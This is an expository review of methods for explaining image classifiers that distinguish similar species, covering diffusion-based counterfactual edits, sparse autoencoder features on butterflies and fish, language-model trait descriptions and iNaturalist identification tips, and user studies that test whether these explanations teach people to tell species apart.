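A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Near a given photograph, small changes alter a species' score by roughly a weighted sum, Σ w_i δ_i, where δ_i is the change to number *i* and w_i is the score's sensitivity to it. If a program moves every number by the same tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε Σ |w_i|. Because the sum has so many terms, this can change the classifier's answer even when ε is too small to see. The altered picture, called an adversarial example, looks the same to a person, but the classifier assigns it to another class. *Reproducibility study on how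 to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the change as often barely visible and similar to random noise, whereas a counterfactual should make a small but meaningful change, ideally to one concept at a time.

*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) sets three requirements for the altered picture. The classifier must assign it to the target class with high probability, it must look like a natural photograph, and it must stay close to the original. Adversarial examples meet the first requirement and, in terms of pixels, the third, but they don't show the viewer which features the classifier has learned.

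### Keeping the picture realistic

To satisfy the second requirement, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise. During training, a program mixes each picture x_0 with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As the step *t* increases, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the last versions are almost pure noise. The network learns to predict the noise in each version. It can then start with noise and remove a little at a time until a picture emerges. Because it has learned from natural photographs, it tends to remove the faint speckle that turns an image into an adversarial example.

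To make a counterfactual, the program adds noise to the original photograph up to the halfway point, and the diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. At every step, the program also adjusts the picture to increase the classifier's probability for the target class and to reduce the distance from the original photograph. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues scale both adjustments to a standard size, so the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers.

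With an ordinary classifier, this still isn't enough. An attempt to turn a ringlet butterfly into a monarch raised the classifier's probability for "monarch" to 0.47 without meaningfully changing the picture. The classifier's gradient, the direction in which its score rises fastest, was too noisy to guide the edit. A second attempt used the gradient of another classifier, trained to resist adversarial noise. Wherever that gradient was more than 30 degrees from the first classifier's, it was rotated to within 30 degrees. The probability then rose to 0.98, and the picture gained visible features of a monarch. In a separate comparison on general images, using a noise-resistant classifier, 20 people judged the changes meaningful in 62.0% of the pictures and rated 34.7% of the pictures realistic.

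In *DiG-IN* (2024), Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein manage without the second classifier. They search through the inputs of Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, for a picture that scores well on

log p(target class) − distance from the original

where the distance counts only changes outside the animal. Their examples include Caltech-UCSD birds. A bronzed cowbird becomes a yellow-headed blackbird and a great crested flycatcher becomes a house sparrow, each with a probability of 0.99 from the classifier. The search starts with a description of the original photograph in which the program has replaced the name of the species. Changing the name alone often leaves the classifier unconvinced and alters more of the picture than necessary, so the classifier does contribute to the result.

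But the generator also affects the altered image. Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of captioned pictures and may well have learned roughly what a yellow-headed blackbird looks like. If the cowbird's head turns yellow, the classifier may have required the change, or the generator may have added it because it was given the species' name. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) objects to generated counterfactuals in general because they use one black box to explain another.

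Their alternative uses real images. For a brain scan that a classifier labels healthy, the program finds the most similar scan labelled diseased and identifies the smallest set of its pixels that is enough to produce that label. It then shifts the pixel values in a small patch of the healthy scan towards those values until the classifier's label changes. Kelly and colleagues accept that the result may be medically implausible, since they want to audit the classifier. A plausible picture is more useful to a beginner who wants to recognise a live bird, but it leaves some uncertainty about where the changes came from.

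Recent work has focused on making the pictures better and faster to produce. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) splits the classifier's push into a part in line with the generator's own direction and a part against it, and weakens only the second. It also restores the original pixels in every region the edit was not supposed to change. Its animal tests turn cougars into cheetahs, chestnut horses into zebras and Persian cats into Egyptian cats. People can already tell these animals apart easily, so the tests don't show whether the method would find a difference as small as the tip of a tern's bill.

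Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, build the classifier into the generator and control the edit through a layer of concepts that people can interpret. This should make each change easier to describe. If someone has to choose the concepts beforehand, the method has the same limitation for discovery as the list of 77 bird attributes.

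### DIFFusion

In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) work with two species that most people confuse, the monarch and the viceroy, both orange butterflies with black veins. Their method, DIFFusion, edits a picture without using a classifier to guide the edit. They consider this an advantage when photographs are scarce, and point out that optimising a picture against a classifier is very close to searching for an adversarial example.

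DIFFusion begins by working out how the diffusion model could have produced the photograph. In the version they use, each step of generation adds some fresh noise:

x_{t−1} = μ(x_t, c) + σ_t z_t

Here μ is the model's estimate of the slightly cleaner picture, z_t is the fresh noise, σ_t sets its strength, and *c* is a list of numbers that describes what the picture should contain. To invert a photograph, the program creates a noisy version of it for every step and solves the equation for the noise:

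z_t = (x_{t−1} − μ(x_t, c)) / σ_t

Running the model with these noise maps and the same *c* reproduces the original photograph. The maps preserve the individual butterfly, its pose and position, and the flower it sits on.

The description *c* comes from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, which converts any photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. DIFFusion averages the embeddings of all the viceroy photographs, subtracts the average for the monarchs, and adds the difference to the embedding of the monarch it wants to change:

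ĉ = c + ω (mean of viceroys − mean of monarchs)

The factor ω, set to 2 for the butterflies, controls how strong the shift is. Finally, the diffusion model regenerates the picture from the old noise maps and the new description ĉ. The program can skip some of the early steps, which keeps the result closer to the original.

To find the smallest sufficient edit, Chiquier and colleagues generate ten versions of the image with increasingly strong edits and keep the first one that changes the answer of a group of three classifiers. After they adapted the diffusion model to butterfly photographs, the method changed the answer in every test case, compared with only 31% without the adaptation. For most of their data sets, using more than about 50 photographs per class did not bring the results any closer to the originals.

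When DIFFusion edits a picture of a monarch butterfly to look like a viceroy, a black line appears across the wing. Entomologists already use this line to identify viceroys, and it is encouraging that the program rediscovered it without being given that information. Chiquier and colleagues also point to a smaller head with fewer dots, and to dots that look scalier. They noticed these differences in the generated pictures, so confirming that they hold for the species would require a series of real specimens.

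Altering an image has an advantage over cell swapping for learners because both pictures show the same butterfly in the same pose. When a learner flips quickly between them, the line appears and disappears while almost everything else stays the same. Chiquier and colleagues used such transitions to teach people to tell the two species apart.

We learn less about the butterflies from the automatic scores. One is how often the classifiers change their answer, and the other is LPIPS, which uses a network to measure how different two pictures look. *TaxaAdapter* (2026), which generates pictures of species from across the tree of life, reports that LPIPS and similar measures correlate only weakly with the traits that define a species. A generated viceroy could score well on LPIPS and still have the line in the wrong place. *TaxaAdapter* instead has a language model describe the visible traits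 in real and generated pictures, and compares the descriptions.

### Explaining a classifier or two sets of photographs

DIFFusion and the swapping method of Goyal and colleagues both produce counterfactuals, but the swapping method measures how a change, such as a new bill, affects one particular classifier's answer. DIFFusion computes its edit from the average embeddings of two sets of photographs, before any classifier has processed the result. The edit therefore shows how the two sets differ as CLIP represents them and as the diffusion model generates them.

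The edited butterfly has a new line, a new head and new dots, and any one of these may have been enough to change the classifiers' answer. To find out which of them a classifier relies on, someone would have to undo the changes one at a time and run the classifier again after each.

A difference of averages also ignores how much photographs vary within a species. As an invented example, suppose one number in the embedding reflects how green the background is. It averages 0.5 for monarchs and 0.3 for viceroys, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both. Another number reflects the black line and averages 0 for monarchs and 0.1 for viceroys, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in both. DIFFusion's shift changes the background twice as much as the line, even though the line is by far the better field mark. Berg and Belhumeur ranked the classifiers in their visual field guide by a score that divides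 the squared gap between the averages by the variation. That score would be 1 for the background and 100 for the line. A classifier trained to separate the species would also tend to favour the line.

Chiquier and colleagues found a real case of this with two grasses, squirreltail and Canada wild rye. Squirreltail grows in dry places and Canada wild rye in humid ones, and the photographs they used reflect that. When DIFFusion turned one grass into the other, it changed the background more than the plant. When it was used on dachshunds and corgis, it mainly changed the dog's shape and size, even though the photographs also had different backgrounds, jungle and desert. Chiquier and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the dogs stand out from their surroundings, while the grasses blend in.

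Someone who only wants to learn about butterflies may not care whether a trait came from a classifier or from comparing photographs, as long as it is real. But a classifier that correctly identifies new photographs provides some evidence that the features it uses are reliable, and DIFFusion's edits lack that evidence. The three classifiers that check the edits were trained on the same collections of photographs, so they could use a humid background as a sign of Canada wild rye as readily as the shape of the plant.

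## How are unnamed traits found in a model and put into words?

DIFFusion added a black line that no one had specified to a picture of a butterfly, but a person still had to notice it. Researchers can also look for unnamed traits in a network's activations by searching for patterns that recur across thousands of photographs and checking which ones differ between two species. Many standard tools for studying activations cannot do this because they require someone to name the pattern first.

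### Probes and concept vectors

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a network represents the black tip of a common tern's bill. She collects photographs of bills with and without the tip, records the network's activations *x* for each, and fits a very simple classifier to them:

p(black tip) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

This is a linear probe. If it gives the right answer on new photographs, the activations contain information about the tip, though the network may not use that information to name the species.

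A concept vector addresses this second point. The weights *w* give the direction in which the activations move when a bill has a black tip. The researcher can then calculate how fast the score of species *k* would rise if the activations moved in that direction:

sensitivity = (gradient of s_k with respect to x) · w

If this is positive for most photographs of common terns, a black tip probably counts as evidence for that species in this network.

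Both methods require someone to first sort photographs by whether they show a black tip, which a person who has never noticed the tip cannot do. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues therefore class them as tools for confirmation.

Looking at activations one at a time to see what each responds to sometimes works, as it did for Olah's dog heads. But networks seem to represent more patterns than they have activations, by giving each pattern its own combination of many activations. A single activation then contributes to several unrelated patterns, so the photographs that raise it may have nothing obvious in common.

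### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the activations of an image patch as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which it learns from the activations themselves:

f = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here *x* is the list of activations for one patch and *f* is the list of feature values, most of which should be zero. ReLU again replaces negative values with zero. Each column of the matrix W_dec is one dictionary entry, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *x*. The autoencoder also learns the numbers in W_enc, b_enc and b_dec. In Beattie and colleagues' main experiments, *x* has 1,024 numbers and the dictionary has 16,384 entries.

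Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge for using features, and λ sets how high it is.

An invented example shows why the penalty on feature values matters. Suppose each patch has only two activations, and the dictionary contains the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can perfectly reconstruct a patch with activations (0.6, 0.8) by combining the first entry at 0.6 with the second at 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or by using the third entry alone at 1, for a penalty of λ. Training favours the single entry. If many patches of red plumage have activations close to (0.6, 0.8), the third entry becomes a feature for red plumage, although nobody labelled any plumage as red. The program also keeps every dictionary entry at length 1, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty by making the entries longer and the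 feature values smaller.

The version that worked best in these experiments replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, keeping only the *k* largest feature values for each patch. It also has to reconstruct the activations from only the first part of the dictionary, at several lengths of that part, which pushes the more general patterns to the front.

The result is a value for every feature on every patch of every photograph. To find out what a feature represents, a person looks at the photographs in which its value is highest and at where on the animal the highest-valued patches lie.

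Beattie and colleagues first tested this on photographs of everyday scenes in which people had outlined the objects. They counted how many of 151 classes had at least one feature that picked them out reasonably well. A basic sparse autoencoder had such a feature for 26% of the classes, the best version for 58%, and principal component analysis, a standard way of summarising data, for 8%. An older method that sorts patches into clusters gave a cluster of roads as its best match for "person".

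### Fish anatomy

In the next test, which was closer to taxonomy, Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on activations from 56,300 photographs of fish. They then tested the features on 4,600 other photographs in which ten body parts had been outlined. For seven of the ten parts, including the head, the eye and the dorsal fin, at least one feature had an average precision of 0.3 or higher. Average precision is 1 if a feature's value is higher on every patch of the body part than on any other patch.

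The autoencoder recovered parts that cover many patches better than rare ones, some of which it largely missed. This is a serious limitation for identifying species, where the useful difference is often small. The program divides each fish photograph into 256 patches, and at that scale the black tip of a tern's bill might take up one patch or part of one. The tip also wouldn't show in photographs of a bird facing away. More photographs, or photographs chosen to show the bill, might help.

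A feature for the dorsal fin, like a heatmap, only marks a place on the animal and doesn't show how one species' fin differs from another's.

### Ranking features by species

To find differences between two species, Beattie and colleagues rank the features by what they call selectivity. For each feature, they reduce a photograph to one number, the feature's highest value on any patch. They then compare every photograph of the first species with every photograph of the second. *U* is the number of pairs in which the first species has the higher value, with ties counting as half, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of photographs:

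selectivity = 2 | U / (n₁ n₂) − 0.5 |

Suppose a feature's highest values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 in four photographs of one species, and 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0 in four photographs of another. The first three values are each higher than all four of the other species' values, and the 0.2 is higher than three of them. *U* is therefore 15 out of 16 pairs, or 0.9375, and the selectivity is 2 × |0.9375 − 0.5| = 0.875. A feature that separates the species perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. The absolute value makes the score the same whichever species has more of the feature.

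Since the score depends only on order, a single extreme photograph cannot distort it much. But a feature that is always very slightly higher in one species scores as well as one that is always much higher, and the slight difference may be too small for a person to see. The formula also does not distinguish the animal from the rest of the photograph. If a museum had placed a ruler next to every specimen of one species and none of the other, a feature that detects rulers would score 1.

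### Mimetic butterflies

*Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are butterfly species that mimic each other. Where their subspecies live side by side, natural selection has made their wings almost identical, and biologists have spent decades working out the small differences that remain. The butterflies make a good test because the species are hard to tell apart but the differences between them are known.

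Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on 24,800 *Heliconius* photographs and ranked the features for three pairs of mimics, using only pictures of the upper side of the wings. A co-author who is an expert on *Heliconius* wing patterns then examined the top five features for each pair and judged whether each matched a known diagnostic trait.

| Pair (*erato* / *melpomene*) | Trait matched by the top feature | Matches in the top five | Remaining features |
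|---|---|---|---|
| *cyrbia* / *cythera* | Fringe of the hindwing | 3 | Two diffuse patterns, possibly the shape of the red forewing patch |
| *lativitta* / *malleti* | Black bar or striping on the hindwing | 5 | None |
| *notabilis* / *plesseni* | Position of the red forewing patch | 4 | A white patch on the upper forewing |

The top feature matched a known trait in all three pairs, and 12 of the 15 features matched overall. But within each pair, all the matching features correspond to the same trait, so the 12 matches cover only three traits. A learner who studied the top five features for *lativitta* and *malleti*, for example, would learn one field mark. This repetition occurs partly because the ranking pools features from several autoencoders, which can each learn the same pattern.

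The expert's judgements also have no independent check, because one person made them all. The expert was strict in at least one respect, not counting the two diffuse patterns even though they may well represent a known trait.

The white patch on the forewing is the most interesting of the 15 features for anyone looking for new traits because, according to Beattie and colleagues, no diagnostic trait in that part of the wing is well documented for this pair. The patch could be a real difference that biologists have overlooked, one they know but have seldom written about, or a chance match among thousands of features. To find out, someone would have to measure it on specimens that were not used in the ranking. Beattie and colleagues present the whole experiment as rediscovery. They do not claim the patch as a discovery, and they leave the search for unknown traits to future work.

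In the ranking for the *lativitta* and *malleti* pair, the *melpomene* photograph with the highest value of the top feature unexpectedly turned out to show a mislabelled *erato*. Finding misidentified specimens is a modest use for the method, but museums could probably benefit from it soon because an expert can check each suspicious specimen directly.

### Features without a classifier

The activations in the butterfly experiment come from DINOv3, a general vision model trained on images without labels, rather than from a species classifier. The autoencoder was also trained without labels, and the program uses the subspecies names only to calculate *U*. A biologist could therefore use the same dictionary to compare males with females, or one valley with another, by sorting the photographs differently. But a high selectivity shows only that a feature separates two groups of photographs, not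 that any classifier relies on it.

In principle, the same dictionary could explain a classifier. Take one whose final list of activations *a* is the average over all patches and whose species scores are weighted sums of that list. Replacing each patch's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction gives

log(p_A / p_B) ≈ Σ_i f̄_i (w_A − w_B) · d_i + constant

where f̄_i is the average value of feature *i* over the photograph and d_i is its dictionary entry. The unnamed activations in the answer to "why a common tern and not an Arctic tern?" become a sum over features, and each term measures how far one feature pushed the decision towards one species. A person could inspect the largest terms and ignore the rest.

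In the tests on everyday photographs, even the best autoencoder's reconstruction left between 21% and 27% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and a classifier could be using some of what it missed. Training an autoencoder twice on the same data can also produce different features, so a feature that appears in only one run needs particular caution.

### Sentences about birds

Even a perfect feature is only a list of numbers and a set of highlighted photographs, so someone has to describe the trait in words before a birdwatcher can look for it in the field.

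Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, worked on a program that gives a one-sentence reason for each identification. For a cardinal, it might mention the red plumage, the red beak and the black face. The program had learned from descriptions that people wrote for the Caltech-UCSD birds, ten for each photograph. It writes one word at a time, choosing according to

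p(next word | words so far, photograph, predicted species)

The predicted species is one of the program's inputs. Most cardinals have a red beak, so the program can learn to mention a red beak whenever the predicted species is "cardinal", whether or not the beak is visible. Training also rewards sentences that are typical of one species, which further encourages stock phrases.

To correct this, Hendricks and colleagues have the program write 100 candidate sentences for each photograph and cut them into phrases such as "red beak". A second network searches the photograph for each phrase and draws a box around the best match. A third, the critic, scores how well the phrases fit their boxes, and the program chooses the highest-scoring sentence that is also fluent. The critic learned from pairs of sentences, one correct and one with a detail swapped, such as "yellow beak" for "yellow belly".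 For each pair, training reduces

max(0, S_wrong − S_right + 1)

which reaches zero only when the correct sentence scores at least one point more than the altered one.

Crowd workers then checked the sentences against 2,000 photographs. Every phrase was correct in 62% of the sentences with the critic, compared with 52% without it. In one error, the program described a black-billed bird as having a red beak because the bird was holding a red fruit.

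The crowd workers judged only whether the words fitted the photograph, and a sentence can do that without describing the classifier. For example, a cardinal's black face may be visible and typical of the species but have no effect on the classifier's answer. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They call their sentences rationalizations, which give evidence for a decision, as opposed to explanations of a network's intermediate activations.

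In one example, the output of Hendricks and colleagues' program was that a crested auklet is not a red-faced cormorant because it doesn't have a long flat bill. The program looked for a phrase that was typical of cormorants but hard to match to the photograph of the auklet. Goyal and colleagues' cell-swapping method also chose the bill for these two species, but it measured how the classifier's output changed when the bill did, so only its result is evidence about a classifier.

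Later systems describe how two whole sets of images differ. VisDiff, from 2024, uses one model to caption a sample of images from each set and a language model to propose differences from the captions. It then uses CLIP to measure how well each proposed sentence fits every image, and ranks the sentences by how well they separate the two sets. This ranking resembles selectivity, but applied to sentences. It gives some protection against invented differences, because a sentence that fits both sets equally well ranks low. But it can only rank what the language model has proposed, and a caption such as "a white bird standing on a beach" contains nothing that would lead the language model to propose the colour of the bill tip.

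### Having a language model describe the features

Pahuja, Stevens and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images*, combine the two approaches. A sparse autoencoder selects places on an animal, and a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, describes them. Their photographs come from BIOSCAN-5M, a large collection of insect and other arthropod specimens. The procedure has four steps:

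1. The autoencoder, which has 24,576 features, processes every photograph with a species label, and the program records which features exceed a threshold.
2. For each species, the program selects features that make up a larger share of all recorded features in that species than in its genus as a whole.
3. It draws red boxes around the patches where a selected feature is active, in three photographs of the same species.
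4. The language model identifies the body part in each box, describes its shape, size, colour and texture, and lists what the three photographs have in common. Its instructions tell it to answer "background" if a box contains no body part, and not to use outside knowledge.

The procedure produced about 80,000 descriptions for 19,000 photographs of 736 species. With a commercial model, describing 100,000 more would cost roughly $80, far less than paying specialists to do it.

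For the accuracy test, three raters, all co-authors of the paper, scored 30 descriptions for each version of the procedure on a scale from 1 to 5. Descriptions based on the boxes averaged 3.91, while those the language model wrote from the same number of unmarked photographs averaged 3.15. Besides the raters' ties to the paper, the comparison also favours the boxes because the language model tends to describe the whole animal without them, and a long list of traits has more chances to include a mistake than a short note about a leg.

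The scale measures whether the language model named the right body part and described it correctly, not whether the trait helps to identify the species. For *Agyneta straminicola*, a small spider, the description is "Leg: Thin, elongated, light brown, segmented." Pahuja and colleagues give the same description for *Thymoites guanicae*, a spider from a different family, so although it is accurate for both species, it doesn't help to tell them apart.

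The way the program selects features may be partly to blame. It keeps a feature only if three conditions hold:

share in species > t, share in genus > t, share in species > share in genus

where *t* is 0.3% in the main test. A feature with a share of 1.1% in the species and 1.0% in the genus passes, although it hardly distinguishes the species from its relatives. Now take a feature that occurs only in this species, with a share of 1%. If the species accounts for a tenth of the recorded features in its genus, the feature's share in the genus is 0.1%, and the program rejects it. The second condition can therefore eliminate the most distinctive features. Ranking by selectivity against each similar species would avoid this.

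Pahuja and colleagues also used the descriptions to train BioCLIP, a model that matches pictures of organisms with text, and tested it on field photographs of insects. Training with only the species names raised its accuracy from 34.8% to 39.6%, and adding the trait descriptions for the same training photographs raised it to 39.9%.

### Where the words come from

A language model's training text probably includes many field guides. If someone shows the model pictures of a monarch and a viceroy and asks how they differ, it may mention the black line across the viceroy's hindwing. The answer would be the same whether the model detected the line in the picture or drew on a description in its training text.

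This hardly matters for a beginner, as long as the sentence is true, but it matters a great deal for discovery because text can only supply differences that somebody has already written down. Even a sentence that matches no known trait isn't proof of a discovery, since language models also make things up.

Pahuja and colleagues' prompt reduces the risk by leaving out the species' name and directing the language model to a particular patch of the animal. But a model that recognises the animal can still draw on its training, even when instructed not to, and general information about insects is enough to produce a plausible description. This happened with the fly *Diplonevra nitidula*, when the boxes fell on the background. The largest model in the comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, correctly reported that the regions had no visible traits in common. A smaller version described a transparent, delicate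 wing. GPT-5 mini described pale wings, dark jointed legs and a glossy body, none of which were in the boxes. Yet GPT-5 mini received the highest ratings of the three overall, averaging 4.04, so high ratings evidently don't rule out descriptions that aren't based on the marked region.

Researchers could turn accidents like this into a deliberate test by moving some of the boxes to the wrong place and checking whether the description changes. They could also edit the photographs, for example by giving an Arctic tern a black bill tip, and check whether the language model describes the altered bird or the usual one. If the model passes both tests, its descriptions are probably based on the picture.

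That still wouldn't connect the sentence to a classifier. Pahuja and colleagues' autoencoder works on a general vision model trained without labels, so their descriptions cannot show how a classifier identifies a species. To show that, researchers would have to start with features known to affect a classifier's score, then check that removing the described trait from the photograph changes the score as predicted. Otherwise the language model might describe a leg as "thin" when the classifier responds to its colour.

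### iNaturalist's identification tips

The nonprofit iNaturalist runs an online platform where people post photographs of wild organisms and others identify them. Its image classifier suggests species, and people who correct those suggestions often explain their reasoning in short remarks. In June 2025, iNaturalist announced that Google's philanthropic arm had granted it $1.5 million to build generative AI tools that help people identify species. The announcement caused an outcry among users, as Scientific American reported in *Why iNaturalist Users Freaked Out over a Google AI Grant*.

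The first result was a separate demonstration, released in December 2025, that summarised how to identify about 150 species (iNaturalist, 2025). The summaries came from people's remarks, not from the classifier. iNaturalist gathered 1.27 million remarks and comments by 32 people, four of them its own staff, and removed those that were very short or not attached to an identified species. It kept species with at least 50 remarks from at least three people, and had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise the remarks. Each summary linked to the originals. One identifier wrote on iNaturalist's forum that the demonstration had repeated points they had never seen anyone else make.

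This solves the source problem differently, since a reader can trace each tip to a person and a photograph. It also means the summaries contain nothing the contributors didn't already know. Users found other faults with an early example. One objected that the monarch summary made the same point twice and used words such as "subterminal". A good guide, this user said, would show a monarch and a viceroy side by side, with an arrow pointing to the band on the viceroy's hindwing. Another contributor, who mostly identifies common garter snakes on the Californian coast, pointed out that snakes there nearly always have red heads, while those in the eastern United States look quite different. A summary of those remarks would therefore mislead someone in New York.

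iNaturalist took a simpler approach in 2026, when *New search and sort tool for identifying* announced a tab on each species page where users nominate helpful remarks and vote on them. No language model rewrites the remarks or chooses which ones to show, though iNaturalist may later use AI to help sort them. *How to use Identification Tips*, an iNaturalist help page last updated in June 2026, recommends tips that describe traits visible in the photograph and compare similar species. Users have pointed out that only remarks attached to an identification qualify, but experts often explain themselves in a later comment, after someone asks why the bird isn't the other species.

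## Do people learn to tell species apart from these explanations?

Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists have tested explanations of classifiers on people who knew little or nothing about the species. Their field, machine teaching, uses a model to choose or annotate the material a person learns from.

### Heatmaps as feedback

Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, recruited learners on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Some learned to identify five butterfly species from iNaturalist photographs. The monarch, viceroy and queen look much alike from below, while the red admiral and cabbage white are easy to pick out. Others learned to sort retinal scans into healthy eyes and two kinds of disease, or to recognise three handwritten Chinese characters.

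Each person saw 20 pictures, one at a time, chose a class for each, and was then shown the right answer. For some people a heatmap came with the answer, alternating with the picture every half second. Everyone then classified 20 new pictures without any feedback. About 40 people took part for each combination of subject and teaching method. These are the average scores on the new pictures, in per cent:

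| Subject | Random pictures, answer only | Random pictures, answer and heatmap | Selected pictures, answer only | Selected pictures, answer and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies | 65.2 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 68.3 |
| Retinal scans | 51.1 | 62.6 | 64.6 | 72.4 |
| Chinese characters | 47.1 | 58.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |

Guessing would give 20% for the butterflies and 33% for the scans and the characters. The first two columns give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the heatmap. The heatmap added about 12 points for the scans and the characters but only 2 for the butterflies. In later trials of the same design, individual scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that spread and 40 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages is 18 × √(2/40), or about 4 points, so a gain of 2 could easily be chance.

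Mac Aodha and colleagues attribute the good heatmaps for the retinal scans to the pictures, which are well aligned and have no confusing background. Wild butterflies, by contrast, sit at many angles among leaves and flowers. Many learners still confused the three similar species at the end of the lesson, though this is partly obscured in the average score because the other two species are easy. Error rates that Wang and Vasconcelos later published show that some people who had studied random butterfly pictures learned little. The group identified viceroys correctly 48% of the time and mistook them for monarchs 42% of the time.

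In the last two columns, a program selected the 20 pictures with the help of a simple model of the learner. The model assumes that a learner holds some rule *h*, such as "orange with black veins means monarch", and may abandon it after a mistake. The probability that the learner holds rule *h* after a set of pictures T is

P(h | T) ∝ P(h) × Π 1 / (1 + exp(−α y h(x)))

The product has one factor for each picture that the rule gets wrong. For each picture *x*, h(x) is the rule's score for a class, *y* is 1 if the picture belongs to that class and −1 if it doesn't, and α sets how firmly learners stick to their current rule when they answer. With α = 0.5, the value in the experiments, a rule that scored a picture at 2 for the wrong class keeps about 27% of its earlier weight. Mac Aodha and colleagues' version is meant to weaken wrong rules further when the picture is typical of its class and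 when the heatmap is compact, on the assumption that compact heatmaps are easier to interpret. The program repeatedly adds the picture that should reduce the learner's expected errors the most.

This worked badly for the Chinese characters, where the selected pictures with heatmaps did worse than random pictures with heatmaps. The fourth picture was an unusual example of the same character as the third. Nearly everyone got it wrong, and it may have misled all the learners in this group, since they all saw the same sequence. The program had relied on a neural network's measure of which characters look alike. Mac Aodha and colleagues then asked 51 people to group the characters by appearance, rebuilt the model of the learner from their answers, and scored the heatmaps by hand. Learners' accuracy rose from 46.4% to 65.4%. A network can evidently classify the characters well and still be poor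 at predicting which ones people will find similar.

### Explaining the learner's mistake

A heatmap for the correct species is the same whichever wrong answer the learner gave, so Goyal and colleagues used their cell-swapping method to give feedback specific to the mistake. They recruited 26 graduate students in machine learning and taught them two bird species per session, labelled Alpha and Bravo. During training, the students classified nine photographs with an example of each species on the screen. A student who chose the wrong species saw two photographs marked with the parts that best distinguished it from the correct one. In other sessions, the feedback was a Grad-CAM heatmap or only a statement that the answer was wrong. The students then classified five test photographs without the examples. On average, each student completed 6.2 sessions of just under four minutes.

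Test accuracy was 78.77% with the counterfactual explanations, 74.29% with Grad-CAM and 71.09% with right-or-wrong feedback. Guessing would give 50%. The advantage over right-or-wrong feedback was significant only at an 87% confidence level, below the usual 95%. The advantage over Grad-CAM was significant only at a 51% confidence level, which is hardly any evidence, and Goyal and colleagues say this comparison needs further study.

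Nine people with no knowledge of machine learning also took the test. They scored 72.4% with the counterfactual explanations and 61.7% without any explanations. The comparison is based on only 225 answers, from five sessions per person, but it suggests that people don't need technical training to use the explanations.

The design may have kept the effect small. Explanations appeared only after mistakes, and someone guessing between two species will be right about half the time, so even a student who learned nothing would have seen only four or five explanations in a session.

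In their paper on SCOUT, Wang and Vasconcelos write that this experiment showed counterfactual feedback to be "much more effective" than right-or-wrong feedback or other simple strategies, but the confidence levels do not support that claim. They also write that the experiment was run on Mechanical Turk, although the participants were graduate students.

### The control with random highlights

Wang and Vasconcelos rightly objected to the earlier design because a student who sees a whole photograph with a box on it may learn from something outside the box. In their own experiment, they darkened everything except the highlighted region and told learners not to be distracted by the dark parts. They taught learners to distinguish two species, the Kentucky warbler and the hooded warbler (*Setophaga citrina*). Individuals vary a lot within both species, and colour alone does not separate the two.

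The learners first saw 20 photographs, and all of them chose the option "don't know". They then studied ten pairs of photographs with SCOUT's highlights and averaged 95% on 20 questions with two options each. A second group, who studied the same kind of pairs with the whole image highlighted, averaged 77%. A third group, who were not told that the highlights in their photographs were in random places, averaged 60%.

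The third group matters because highlights could help for reasons unrelated to the classifier, such as making people slow down or compare one part of the bird at a time. Random highlights encourage the same behavior but contain no information about the species. If the third group had also reached 95%, the experiment would have shown only that highlights help people concentrate.

The random highlights, however, left most of the bird dark, often including the part that distinguishes the species, so people who saw them had less to learn from than people who saw fully lit photographs. The 35-point gap between SCOUT's highlights and the random ones therefore includes both the benefit of good highlights and the harm of bad ones. The 18-point gap between SCOUT's highlights and fully lit photographs is a better estimate of how much the explanations help.

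An average of 95% after ten pairs is impressive, but it comes from a single pair of species. The main text of the paper also omits the number of learners and how much their scores varied, so a reader can't work out how likely an 18-point gap would be by chance. The learners' starting accuracy is uncertain too, because people who answer "don't know" may still do better than 50% when they have to choose.

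### Better explanations or better photographs?

In *A Machine Teaching Framework for Scalable Recognition*, Wang and Vasconcelos (2021) again used the five butterflies and Mechanical Turk. Each experiment had 40 people, with 20 pictures for teaching and 20 for testing, as before. One of their programs, MaxGrad, chooses the teaching pictures by simulating the learner with a neural network. At each step it adds the picture that the network gets most badly wrong to the lesson, then retrains the network on the lesson so far. Their new version, CMaxGrad, also takes into account how hard the region highlighted by SCOUT is for the network. Learners who made a mistake saw a photograph of the right species next to a photograph of the species they had chosen, with the distinguishing regions circled.

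Results in the paper's supplement separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the pictures. Without explanations, learners scored 65.2% with random pictures and 80.3% with pictures chosen by MaxGrad. When Wang and Vasconcelos added counterfactual explanations to the MaxGrad pictures, the score was 83.0%, and with CMaxGrad it was 84.1%.

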